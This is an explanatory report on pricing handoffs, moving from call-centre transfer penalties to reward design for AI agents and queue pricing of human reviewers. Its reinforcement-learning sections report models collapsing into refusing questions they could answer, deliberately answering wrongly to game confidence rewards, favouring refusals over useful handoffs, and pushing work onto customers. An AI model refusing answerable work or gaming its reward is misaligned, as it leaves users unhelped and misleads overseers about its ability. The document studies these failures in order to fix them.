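The bank's managers could see that one worker transferred 37% of calls, but they couldn't tell from the rate alone whether that worker was avoiding effort or was less skilled and right to ask for help. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) analyses this difficulty. In its model, a gatekeeper diagnoses each customer's problem and is less likely to solve more complex ones. The gatekeeper knows the problem's complexity and their own ability, but the firm knows neither.

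They found that a bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always produce the best result, and that the firm may also need to pay for the number of customers served. Otherwise, a worker could refer the right share of cases while seeing very few. If there are two types of gatekeeper with different abilities, the firm can offer two contracts designed so that each type picks the right one, or a single contract that leads both to make the right decisions. In either case, the firm shouldn't expect everyone to have the same referral rate.

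Even a calculating worker can have too strong an incentive to keep cases. *Health Service Gatekeepers* (2004) finds that gatekeepers who must pay for treatment out of a fixed fee have this problem when the expected cost of treatment is less than its benefit. A call centre makes the same mistake if it charges workers the full cost of each transfer but nothing for the harm from a failed call.

In *Referrals*, Garicano and Santos (2004) studied a harder problem, in which the cases that should go to an expert are also the most profitable to keep. Their model has a less skilled and a more skilled professional. Only the one who diagnoses a case knows its value, and neither can observe how hard the other works. Skill and effort add the most value to the best cases, so those should go to the more skilled professional.

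A flat referral fee can't achieve this. Suppose a general lawyer can earn 10 from a weak injury claim and 40 from a strong one, while a trial specialist can earn 12 and 100. The specialist must pay more than 40 to get the strong claims, but at that price the general lawyer will refer the weak ones too. If three in four claims are weak, the average claim is worth only 34 to the specialist, who won't pay that much. Flat fees do work when a specialist refers cases to a generalist, because the specialist wants to keep the strong ones anyway.

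The lawyers can share the income instead. A 45% share of the specialist's earnings gives the general lawyer 45 for a strong claim and 5.4 for a weak one, so only the strong claims are worth referring. But the specialist now keeps only 55% and has less reason to work hard. If effort and earnings fall in proportion, the strong claim brings in 55, and the general lawyer gets about 25, less than the 40 from keeping it. Garicano and Santos proved that this loss of effort grows with the value of the case, until referrals stop.

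They recommend partnerships, in which professionals agree in advance who will handle which cases and how to divide the income, including income from the cases they keep. A partner who refers a case then gives up less income, although partners may also put less effort into their own cases. One common system in law firms bases 60% of each partner's share on work done, 30% on bringing in business and 10% on profit.

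The accounting firm Andersen shows how hard it is to reward both referrals and individual effort. At first its auditors and consultants shared all their income equally, so auditors gladly referred consulting work, but the consultants had little reason to work harder. A 1988 agreement separated the two businesses and had the more profitable one pay 15% of its income to the other. An auditor could then do a consulting job and keep all the income, or refer the job and get 15%. Auditors began to keep the work, and in 1998 the consultants asked an arbitrator to split the firm.

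Most call centres have an easier problem. A worker who gets a bonus for each resolution wants to keep the quick calls and hand off the slow ones, which are often the calls an expert should take. Managers can therefore sort calls correctly with a flat penalty of the right size, even though they can't judge each call. The Andersen problem is more likely in sales. Garicano and Santos mention banks that want their brokers to refer wealthy customers to another department.

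### Phone, chat and chatbots

A transfer penalty usually treats all transfers alike, even though customers prefer some kinds to others. In *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan surveyed 202 people about "cold" transfers, which put the customer in another queue, and "warm" ones, in which the first worker explains the problem to the next. Average satisfaction was 2.53 out of 5 for cold transfers and 3.80 for warm ones. About 72% preferred a warm transfer even if it might mean a longer wait.

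The bank's scorecard deducts 20 points for a transfer, whether it is warm (the worker first explains the problem to the next person) or cold (the worker drops the customer into the queue). If the explanation counts as handling time, a warm transfer may also lose the worker speed points, which would make a cold transfer score better. An operator that wants warm transfers should exclude the explanation from handling time.

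The final version of that work, *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026), derives the best transfer policy for the operator in each channel. A worker on the phone or in a live chat tries a list of solutions in order. After each failure, the worker can continue or make a warm or cold transfer. The best choice depends on how many attempts have failed, how busy the front line is and whether an expert is free. In an extension with a waiting room, the simple rule of transferring once the room was half full came close to the best possible result. The model assumes that workers receive flat pay and act in the firm's interest, so it can help an operator choose a target but not set a bonus.

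A chatbot, by contrast, costs the operator a largely fixed amount to train and can then serve an almost unlimited number of customers at once, so it doesn't need to transfer one customer early to help the next. It also typically can't make warm transfers. In the paper's numerical examples, adding a chatbot didn't always reduce the number of human workers, but it could change the best policy for those workers to one that gave customers better service.

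Customers also choose between channels themselves. Kagan, Hathaway and Dada (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, found that people used a chatbot less often than they would have if they were only trying to save time. One of the main reasons was that they were reluctant to start with a service that might not solve their problem.

A new chatbot can make an old transfer target unfair by taking over easy calls. A team that transfers 5% of easy calls and 30% of hard ones has a transfer rate of 15% if it receives 60 easy calls and 40 hard ones. If the chatbot takes over 40 of the easy calls, the team's rate rises to about 22%, although nobody has changed how they work. An operator that kept the old target would penalise the team for a change in the mix of calls it receives.

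### Comparing the remedies

Reducing the penalty is the simplest remedy, but it might not help much. If the overreaction grows with the size of the penalty, halving it to 5 points would affect staff about as much as a 10-point penalty would affect a calculating worker. If staff are reacting to the mere presence of a penalty, the equivalent would be about 15 points. Hathaway and colleagues compared only one size of penalty with none, so their data can't show which is true, though their preferred explanation suggests the second. An operator could find out by randomly assigning teams different penalties and having experts judge a sample of the calls each team kept and transferred.

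Under a target band, workers get the full bonus if their transfer rate stays within certain limits, so most individual transfers carry no penalty. But a worker close to the upper limit near the end of the month has a strong reason to keep calls that need an expert, and one below the lower limit has a reason to transfer easy ones. Chance alone would also put a worker who handles 100 calls a month and transfers 12% on average outside a band of 8% to 15% in more than one month out of five. If an operator uses a band at all, it should be wide, cover several months and allow for differences in skill and types of call.

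With a shared bonus, both workers earn something when the customer's problem is solved. Garicano and Santos give good theoretical reasons for sharing when workers hoard cases, and support them mainly with examples from professional firms. In a call centre that pays per resolution, however, sharing can encourage workers to hand off too early. If the first worker in the experiment had received 30% of the bonus for every transferred request, a calculating worker would have transferred any request whose second attempt took more than about 11 units, instead of 20.

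The bonus also has to wait until the operator knows that the problem is solved. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) reports an experiment with loan officers at commercial banks. Strong performance pay led them to screen loans more carefully and make more profitable decisions, but deferring the pay weakened the effect. Transferring a call is a different kind of decision from approving a loan, but a bonus that arrives months later may well be less effective in a call centre too.

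Feedback that isn't tied to pay would show workers what happened to their cases, such as which transfers an expert solved in two minutes and which of the calls they kept led to a complaint. It avoids putting a price on transfers, and it may help workers judge their own abilities. But workers may ignore it, or treat a published transfer rate as an unofficial target.

A good record may not be enough of an incentive by itself. *Strategic Referrals among Experts* (2025) models experts whose past success attracts customers. They protect their record when they refer a case that doesn't suit them, but they lose the fee. In the model, concern for reputation doesn't reliably lead them to refer the right cases. Feedback might work better on salaried workers, who lose no fee when they transfer a call.

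For most call centres, feedback with flat pay seems the safest place to start, because it doesn't give workers a financial reason to keep a customer they can't help. A penalty makes more sense where call reviews show many needless transfers, and the operator should then check whether workers wrongly keep more calls.

### What may apply to AI agents

The overreaction to penalties was found in people, and language models may not share it. In the tests described earlier, some models hardly responded to a stated cost. If an operator halved a penalty in such a model's prompt to correct for human overreaction, the model's decisions might get worse or not change.

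Any person or program that successfully maximises resolutions per unit of time has a reason to hand off slow cases, whether or not the psychology of human staff applies to it. A chatbot that can serve everyone at once has less reason to do so, unless its score includes a time limit or a penalty for each step.

*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, considers when an algorithm should take over the decision to transfer. A human can pick up cues that aren't in the customer's data, but the firm can't verify those cues, so it can't fully control how the worker uses them. If an algorithm decides instead, the worker's incentives no longer distort the decision, but the cues are lost. This argument applies best to a fixed routing rule. Incentives can still distort the decision if a developer has trained the AI agent to maximise a score, or if a vendor earns money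 for each case it keeps.

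## Setting the reward for handoffs in model training

Developers of AI agents face much the same problem as managers who set bonuses, because they must score every attempt at a task, including those that end in a handoff. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely.

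### The threshold behind a reward

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and a handoff earns a points, where a can be negative. An agent with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)λ on average if it answers. Answering pays more than handing off when

p − (1 − p)λ > a, or equivalently p > (λ + a)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a handoff reward of −0.5 puts the threshold at 25%, a reward of 0 puts it at 50% and a reward of 0.5 puts it at 75%. The threshold depends on where the handoff reward a lies between the scores for a wrong and a right answer, so a reward of 0 isn't neutral. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a handoff reward of 0 puts the threshold at 90%. With a = 0, the formula is a version of Chow's rule. A developer who knows the right threshold τ can set a = τ(1 + λ) − λ. For a threshold of 70% and λ = 1, this gives a = 0.4.

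The formula describes the best policy under a reward, but training may not produce that policy. Most of the evidence comes from models that learned to abstain, so in most of the experiments below, *a* is the reward for a reply such as "I don't know".

### How a model learns to refuse everything

In the experiment described at the start, a small model trained with a = 0 stopped answering questions it knew. Che and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified account of the decision. An internal number v sets the model's probability of answering, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v), which is 50% when v is 0 and close to zero when v is very negative. On a question that the model gets right with probability p, the reward pushes v up or down in proportion to

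σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · [(1 + λ)p − λ].

The part in square brackets is the average score for answering, so training makes the model more likely to answer questions worth answering and less likely to answer the rest. A model that almost never answers is almost never scored on an answer, so the part in front of the brackets falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

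Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, partly to prevent this kind of drift. The usual anchor pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ in proportion to

σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · (v₀ − v).

The anchor, which penalizes the model for moving away from the original, contains the same shrinking factor. If the original model answered 88% of the time, the anchor pulls more than 400 times harder when the answering rate has dropped to 50% than when it has dropped to 0.01%, even though the model is much further from its starting point at 0.01%. A penalty that measured the difference between the trained and original models in the opposite direction would keep pulling, but developers don't normally use it.

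A model may stop answering even easy questions, which neither formula explains. If each question had its own v, training would settle close to the right threshold. But a network uses many of the same weights for all questions, so pushing v down on the hard ones lowers it on the easy ones too. In Che and colleagues' analysis, this collapse happens only if questions share weights, answering everything in the training mix loses points on average, and the model can abstain.

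For example, suppose λ is 4 and half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model is right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 20% of the time on the hard ones, so an answer earns 0.75 points on average on an easy question and loses 3 on a hard one. Answering everything averages −1.125 points per question, abstaining on everything averages 0, and answering only the easy half averages 0.375. If the model gradually abstains more often, at the same rate on easy and hard questions, its average reward rises from −1.125 towards 0.

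Che and colleagues proved that in this kind of collapse the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the curve flattens much as it does in a successful run. A developer should plot coverage next to the reward, preferably on questions the original model could answer.

Their 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't recover. After 8,000 steps, its median probability of answering questions it knew was below 0.002% in all three runs. At that point, the push from the reward measured zero and the push from the anchor was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a comparison run without the reward signal from hard questions, the push from the reward measured 108 at the same step.

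A 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten steps, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, its median probability of answering was 100% and its mean was 65%, so it still often declined some questions it knew. This was a single run, and few developers would have kept it going for thousands of steps after the reward had levelled off.

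The researchers forced the model to decide in its first word whether to answer, and they haven't tested free-form refusals. They point out that nearly all the frontier models on a 2025 leaderboard of hard factual questions scored below zero with λ = 1, so the losing training mix they chose isn't unusual. Newer models may do better on those questions, though developers tend to train on questions that their models still find hard.

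### When normalisation erases the penalty

Many developers train with group methods, which compare several attempts by the model at the same question. A popular version called GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can cancel the developer's chosen penalty.

The table shows a group of eight attempts in which seven abstain, for 0 points, and one answers.

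| Reward for the only answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Normalised score of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (right) | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| −1 (wrong, λ = 1) | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| −9 (wrong, λ = 9) | −1.125 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

A wrong answer gets the same normalised score whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once answers are rare, training therefore encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, regardless of the penalty λ. Normalisation also removes the effect of the size of the handoff reward a, because only the sign of the difference between the answer's reward and a remains after the division. A developer could set a = 0.4 to get a threshold of 70%, but in groups with few answers, training would still push the threshold towards 50%.

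When answers are common, the designed threshold still determines whether training encourages or discourages answering. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82%, so on a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, training discourages answering while answers are common but encourages it once they are rare. The model ends up answering about once per group, so its abstention rate on such questions depends on the group size, which most developers choose for computational reasons.

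Che and colleagues confirmed these effects by exact calculation and by training a small decision layer on top of a frozen model. Their full-model runs used a method without the division, so normalisation didn't cause the collapses described above. They also proved that it doesn't help to discard groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and sample new ones, as some developers do, because this leaves the average push per attempt unchanged.

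Normalisation can also start a collapse. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed reward of +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, and found that the largest share of the groups influencing early training contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above average in such a group, and normalisation makes a tiny advantage count as much as a large one. Some of their models went on to abstain on everything.

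This may explain a result in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), for which Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05, so the model should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%. It abstained on 99.9% of questions, although it got 49% right when trained with no reward for abstaining. The researchers also suspect that training favours abstention because it takes one step, while a successful search takes several.

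### Adjusting the reward to the question

Three recent methods are designed to prevent this by rewarding abstention less on questions the model can answer. In *KARL*, if any attempt in the group for a question is right, abstentions score −1, the same as wrong answers. If none is right, abstentions score +1. For some questions in a first stage of training, *KARL* instead gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain.

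The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on a set of factual questions.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed reward (+1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

*KARL* gives 7.8 more right answers per hundred questions than the fixed reward, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. If an abstention is worth 0, *KARL* is the best of the four when a wrong answer does between about 0.5 and 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. The fixed reward does better above that range, and the developer shouldn't reward abstention at all below it.

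The threshold behind *KARL*'s reward is also hard to see. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. If the other seven all answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds about 20%. If the other seven all abstain, abstaining earns a guaranteed +1, which is more than answering can be expected to earn, however likely the model is to be right. The first stage of training therefore matters a great deal, because this reward could reinforce a collapse into always abstaining that had already begun.

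*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed reward but adjusts the abstention's score after normalisation. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention, where p̂ is the share of non-abstaining attempts that were right. With one right answer and five wrong ones, abstentions gain 0.67, and with five right and one wrong they lose 0.67. Putting the same adjustment into the reward itself raised the group average on hard questions, which weakened the signal from the few right answers, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

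The final method's gains were small. It beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of test questions, by a measure that combines missed and needless abstentions. If a coin toss had decided each comparison, the chance of a result at least that good would still have been more than one in three. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per method.

Zhang and colleagues measure the model's success rate p on each training question beforehand and give an abstention a reward of 1 − p^γ, where γ is what they call the "courage" factor. On a question that the model solves 30% of the time, an abstention earns 0.70 when γ is 1 but only 0.21 when γ is 0.2. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 also lowers the success rate at which answering and abstaining earn the same average reward, from 50% to about 25%. They also reduce the reward for abstaining when a batch contains more abstentions than expected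 and raise it when there are too few.

The table compares this reward (γ = 0.2) with fixed rewards for abstaining. Some of the models first learned to search by imitating a stronger model.

| Starting point | Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| No imitation | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| No imitation | Adjusted | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
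| After imitation | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| After imitation | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| After imitation | Adjusted | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

After imitation, the adjusted reward produced about as many errors as the fixed one and four more right answers per hundred questions. It also prevented the collapse in the model that hadn't learned to search first. This evidence is better than the evidence for the other two methods, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of task.

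None of the three adjustments reflects what an abstention or a handoff costs the operator. A receiving human's time costs the same whether the agent solves 10% or 60% of such cases. The adjustments help training find a sensible policy, but a developer should still judge the finished model by the operator's real costs.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence s, a number between 0 and 1. Only after training does the operator choose a threshold and hand off the cases below it. The reward for each question is

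α · Y + 1 − (Y − s)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the squared gap from the Brier score. It is a proper score, meaning that the model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being right. The push towards an honest report doesn't fade as the reported confidence approaches zero, as it does with the probability of answering.

The bonus for right answers, α, stops the model from failing on purpose. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. Without the bonus, an honest attempt earns 0.76 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 1. An honest attempt earns more when α > 1 − p, where p is the model's chance of being right, so a bonus of 1 is enough for any question the model has some chance of getting right. Che and colleagues used 2 and recommend more than 1, because with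 exactly 1, improving a nearly hopeless answer adds almost no reward.

In a simulation with λ = 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. A model trained with abstention as an action answered none, while a model trained to report its confidence answered 44.2% and achieved 97% of the best score. With the real 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% during training and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Its confidence reports were still poor, with a Brier score of 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always reporting 50%. The 7-billion-parameter model did much better in its single run, with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

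In both cases, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state. The researchers didn't test whether a model could be trained the same way to state its confidence in words. Many operators would need this because they can't access the internals of a vendor's model.

A confidence report lets an operator raise or lower the handoff threshold when costs change without retraining the model, whereas a model trained to hand off has one threshold built in. For this to work, the report has to be accurate below the current threshold as well as above it. A developer might ignore errors below the threshold because the agent hands off those cases anyway. When Che and colleagues removed the score differences below the threshold in a simulation, the reported confidence rose to the threshold and the policy did no better at any setting they tried.

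### How models game confidence rewards

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to state their confidence in words and found that deliberate failure is a real problem. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 (3B) answered correctly after training with different rewards. The questions require the model to combine several sources, and the harder ones lack a relevant source.

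| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and double-weight Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight of the Brier score has the same effect as halving the bonus, so giving up earns a higher reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. As this calculation predicts, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions. The reward had reintroduced abstention as an action, with a threshold nobody had chosen, and by the end of training the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

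The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the double-weight Brier score and the logarithmic score reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the original version of the questions in the table, with no sources missing, neither lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. A developer who tested a flawed reward only on those questions would probably have approved it.

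Tan and colleagues give three conditions for a reward that a model can't game in this way. Higher confidence must earn more after a right answer and less after a wrong one, an honest report must earn the most on average, and the average reward for honest reports must rise with the chance of being right. The last row of the table shows that the second condition alone isn't enough. Rewards that met all three mostly kept accuracy close to that of the model trained only on right answers. But one cut accuracy on easy mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

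Rewards that meet all three conditions can still favour overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on which they penalise more. Models trained only on right answers were the most overconfident. An overconfident model with a fixed handoff threshold keeps too many cases, so a developer can't judge a confidence reward by accuracy alone.

### T-Tech's reward

The referral-programme agent at T-Tech, whose live trial appears above, shows how a company scored handoffs in practice. Stoianov and colleagues let the agent end its turn by answering, asking a question, handing off to a human operator or returning the customer to general routing. During training it made eight attempts at each of 4,270 past conversations. For answers, the main part of the reward was

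precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage),

where precision is the share of the agent's factual claims that its sources support, and coverage here means the share of the human operator's verified points that the reply includes. The full reward added a bonus for looking up the right documents and reduced the total for breaking service rules.

The team had good reason to be strict about handoffs. A reward for precision alone encourages an agent to write short, evasive replies or pass the customer on, because an agent that claims nothing can't make an unsupported claim. A handoff therefore earned credit only in either of two situations:

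- The customer's latest message matched a list of keywords for requesting a human.
- The conversation required no document search, and none of the eight attempts looked up the customer's records.

All other handoffs earned zero. Even an eligible handoff earned less if another attempt at the same conversation produced a higher-scoring reply.

These conditions are narrower than T-Tech's own instructions, which tell the agent to hand off when the customer asks for an operator, when the case needs an action the agent can't take, or when a dispute remains unresolved. Suppose a customer insists that the company was wrong to refuse a bonus. A careful agent looks up the application, finds the reason for the refusal and explains it. If the customer rejects the explanation without asking for a person, the instructions call for a handoff, but the agent gets no reward for one because it checked the records.

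One attempt that checks the records also disqualifies handoffs in the other seven. If each attempt has a 20% chance of checking, at least one will do so in 83% of conversations. Half of the training conversations required a document search, so in those a handoff could earn credit only through the keywords. An honest refusal in words could earn more, 0.65 before bonuses and penalties, because the reward treated it as covering at least half of the operator's points. The agent therefore had more reason to refuse than to hand the customer to someone who could help.

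The effect on real handoffs is uncertain. On 500 test conversations that human operators had originally handled, the finished agent answered in 88.9% and handed off, asked a question or exited in the other 11.1%. GPT-5.5 did one of those three things in about 28%. An automated judge found that the finished agent addressed the customer's need in 71.5% of cases, compared with 86.0% for GPT-5.5. This measure counts ignored requests for a human as failures, along with irrelevant answers and needless questions, and the paper doesn't report them separately. The live trial's low rate of critical errors suggests that any missed handoffs did limited harm in this service, where the agent only looks up information.

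A company with similar records could mark the past conversations in which a human operator took an action unavailable to the agent, and give handoffs full credit there. That would cover one of the missing situations without rewarding the agent for handing off every hard question. T-Tech avoided the normalisation problem described earlier by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. It also trained without an anchor.

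### Shifting work to the customer

An agent can also leave work to the customer, which doesn't count as a handoff. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a simulated telecoms help desk. The agent had tools for the company's systems, and the customer (played by GPT-4o) could run checks and repairs on the phone. The reward depended on the outcome of the task, not on who did the work.

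During ordinary training, the agent increasingly talked the customer through repairs and used its own tools less. The reward rose at first because this was enough for some tasks. After about 60 steps, most successes came from repairs the customer made, and the agent still struggled with tasks that needed its own tools. Guiding the customer was an easy way to earn reward, so the agent got little practice at anything else.

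The researchers then changed the training to give useful actions with the agent's own tools a larger share of the credit within each conversation. Over the same 70 steps, the average reward reached 0.50 instead of 0.20, and the customer had to do less. The comparison covers one model in one simulated service. Some repairs do require the customer, since a help desk can't restart a phone remotely.

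A containment rate would not show that the agent is shifting work to customers, because no human employee takes over. An operator can count the steps that the agent asks customers to perform and subtract a small amount from the reward for each one the agent could have done itself. If the operator penalized every customer step, the agent would avoid asking a customer to restart a phone, even when that would fix it.

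### What the receiving human adds

In the abstention experiments, the question ends when the model declines it, so a single number a can describe the result. After a handoff, someone works on the case and may succeed or fail. If the human is right with probability h and the handoff costs c in human time, on the scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses λ, the handoff is worth

a = h − (1 − h)λ − c.

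Take λ = 1 and c = 0.2. If the human is right 95% of the time, a should be 0.7, which puts the threshold at 85%. If the human is right only 55% of the time, a should be −0.1, which puts the threshold at 45%. An agent trained with one fixed reward for both kinds of case will keep too many of the first kind or hand off too many of the second. Shaikh's programming test showed that 55% is realistic for hard cases.

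T-Tech's reward has the same gap. It depends on whether a handoff was permissible and whether another attempt produced a good reply, but not on whether the operator solved the customer's problem. A developer could instead base the reward on the result of each handoff, though individual results are noisy and may take weeks to arrive. An average success rate for each type of case is steadier and easier to use during training.

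A fixed reward also gives the agent no reason to help the person who takes over. Suppose that a good summary of the case raises the human's chance of success from 85% to 95%. With λ = 1, the summary is worth 0.2 points, as much as the human's time in the example above. The agent gets none of those points under a fixed reward, and if the reward also penalises long replies, as T-Tech's does, the agent could learn to leave the summary out.

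## Pricing human time and limiting the queue

Every formula so far has included a fixed cost, c, for each handoff. This works if the human would otherwise be idle. But when customers are queuing for the same human, each handoff also delays the other customers, and the delay grows much faster than the number of handoffs.

### What one more case does to a queue

Suppose one expert finishes 10 cases an hour on average. If the agent hands off 8 cases an hour, customers spend an average of half an hour waiting for and talking to the expert. At 9 cases an hour the average is an hour, and at 9.5 it is two hours. If A cases arrive each hour and the expert can finish S, then

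mean time in the system = 1 / (S − A).

This formula comes from the simplest standard model of a queue. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that one expert takes them in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up and that the queue has settled to its long-run average. Real services break all of these assumptions to some degree, but the steep rise doesn't depend on the mix of short and long cases. If every case took exactly six minutes, the average would still rise from 18 minutes at 8 cases an hour to 33 minutes at 9.

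Little's law gives the average number of customers in the system as the arrival rate times the mean time each customer spends there. That number is 4 at 8 cases an hour and 9 at 9 cases an hour, so the extra case adds five customer-hours every hour. The extra customer spends one of those hours, and the other eight spend the remaining four because each stays half an hour longer.

A flat fee for six minutes of the expert's time covers none of this delay. It also leaves out the value of extra staff. At 9 cases an hour, raising capacity from 10 cases an hour to 11 would halve customers' mean time in the system, saving 4.5 customer-hours every hour. An operator could compare that saving with the cost of hiring.

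### Charging for the delay

A congestion price is a charge for a handoff that includes the delay it causes. In the model above, a small increase in the arrival rate adds S/(S − A)² customer-hours per extra case. If an hour of a customer's time costs u, the handoff threshold h − c/w becomes

h − [c + u · S/(S − A)²] / w.

The table uses a human who is always right, with c = 1, u = 0.5 and w = 10.

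| Handoffs per hour | Mean time | Customer-hours added per extra case | Full charge | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.4 | 1.2 | 88% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 | 2.25 | 77.5% |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 10 | 6 | 40% |

With a flat fee of 1, the threshold would be 90% in every row. A flat fee of 2.25 would be right for the middle row, but the agent would then keep too many cases in quiet hours and hand off too many in busy ones. If the agent paid the congestion price, the threshold would rarely fall to 40%, because the agent would start keeping more cases before then, which would shorten the queue.

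An operator can do better still by basing the price of each handoff on the current queue length. Each extra case keeps the system one case fuller until the expert next runs out of work, which takes (n + 1)/(S − A) hours on average if n cases are already there. At 8 arrivals an hour, a handoff therefore adds half a customer-hour if the expert is free and five customer-hours if nine cases are already in the system.

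If the price of a handoff rises and falls with the queue, an agent could keep a customer talking until the queue shortens and the price drops, and nobody would count that time as waiting. The operator should therefore measure waiting time from when the customer asked for a human or the agent had enough evidence to hand off. In Hathaway and colleagues' experiments, human agents overreacted to penalties but responded sensibly to queues, so for them a visible queue may work better than a charge.

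### Using the queue length as a price

Social media companies are extremely short of human reviewers' time. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every 4 million monthly posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents a rule for deciding which posts to send to reviewers. An AI system first keeps or removes each post, and a reviewer can later reverse the decision.

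For each type of post, let r be the expected harm per period if nobody reviews the AI's decision, and let ℓ be the number of periods for which the post matters. Harm here includes removing harmless posts as well as keeping harmful ones. The algorithm, called BACID, sends a post for review when

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The setting β converts harm into queue length. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. With one type of post and a lifetime of 10,000 periods, β is 0.01. If r is 1, the algorithm sends posts for review as long as no more than 100 are waiting, and if r is 0.2, the limit is 20. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm chooses the type for which queue length times reviewing speed is highest.

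To show why simpler rules fail, they consider a platform that receives one post per period and can review one every two periods on average. If it sends nothing for review, its reviewers have nothing to do. If it sends everything, the queue grows without limit, and posts reach a reviewer after most people have seen them. Either way, the loss compared with an ideal system of the same capacity grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. A fixed confidence threshold can do just as badly, because in the worst case every post falls on the wrong side of it.

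BACID's loss grows at most with the square root of a post's lifetime. If posts matter for 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on the loss is about 10 times higher. Lykouris and Weng also proved that no deterministic rule with fixed behaviour can guarantee slower growth.

When r isn't known in advance, a price based on the queue can keep the system from getting the information it needs to estimate r. In one of the researchers' examples, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but videos matter for a much shorter time. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. The system therefore never learns that videos are usually harmful, and it leaves them all up. To fix this, the researchers add a separate queue that holds at most one post at a time, chosen because it is uncertain whether that type of post is harmful. Reviewers always take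 that post first.

### Calculating the price as the queue changes

BACID uses the queue length as a stand-in for the cost of delay. KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues published in October 2026, calculates that cost directly and combines it with the pessimistic estimates of the AI's accuracy described earlier. It sets the charge for a handoff at the expert's fee plus the expected rise in all future costs from adding one more case to the queue. It finds this charge by working backwards from the last round, as in Shaikh's rule for stopping mid-task, and uses it as c in the basic threshold, 1 − c/w.

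In the main tests, the penalty was 1 for an error and 0.03 per round for each waiting case, and the expert's fee was 0.25. A question arrived every round, but the expert had a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. With the fee alone, the system would hand off when its confidence was below 75%. The case's own expected wait lowers that threshold to 69%, even if the queue is empty and no other case arrives. The threshold falls further as the queue grows, and at eight waiting cases the system stops handing off.

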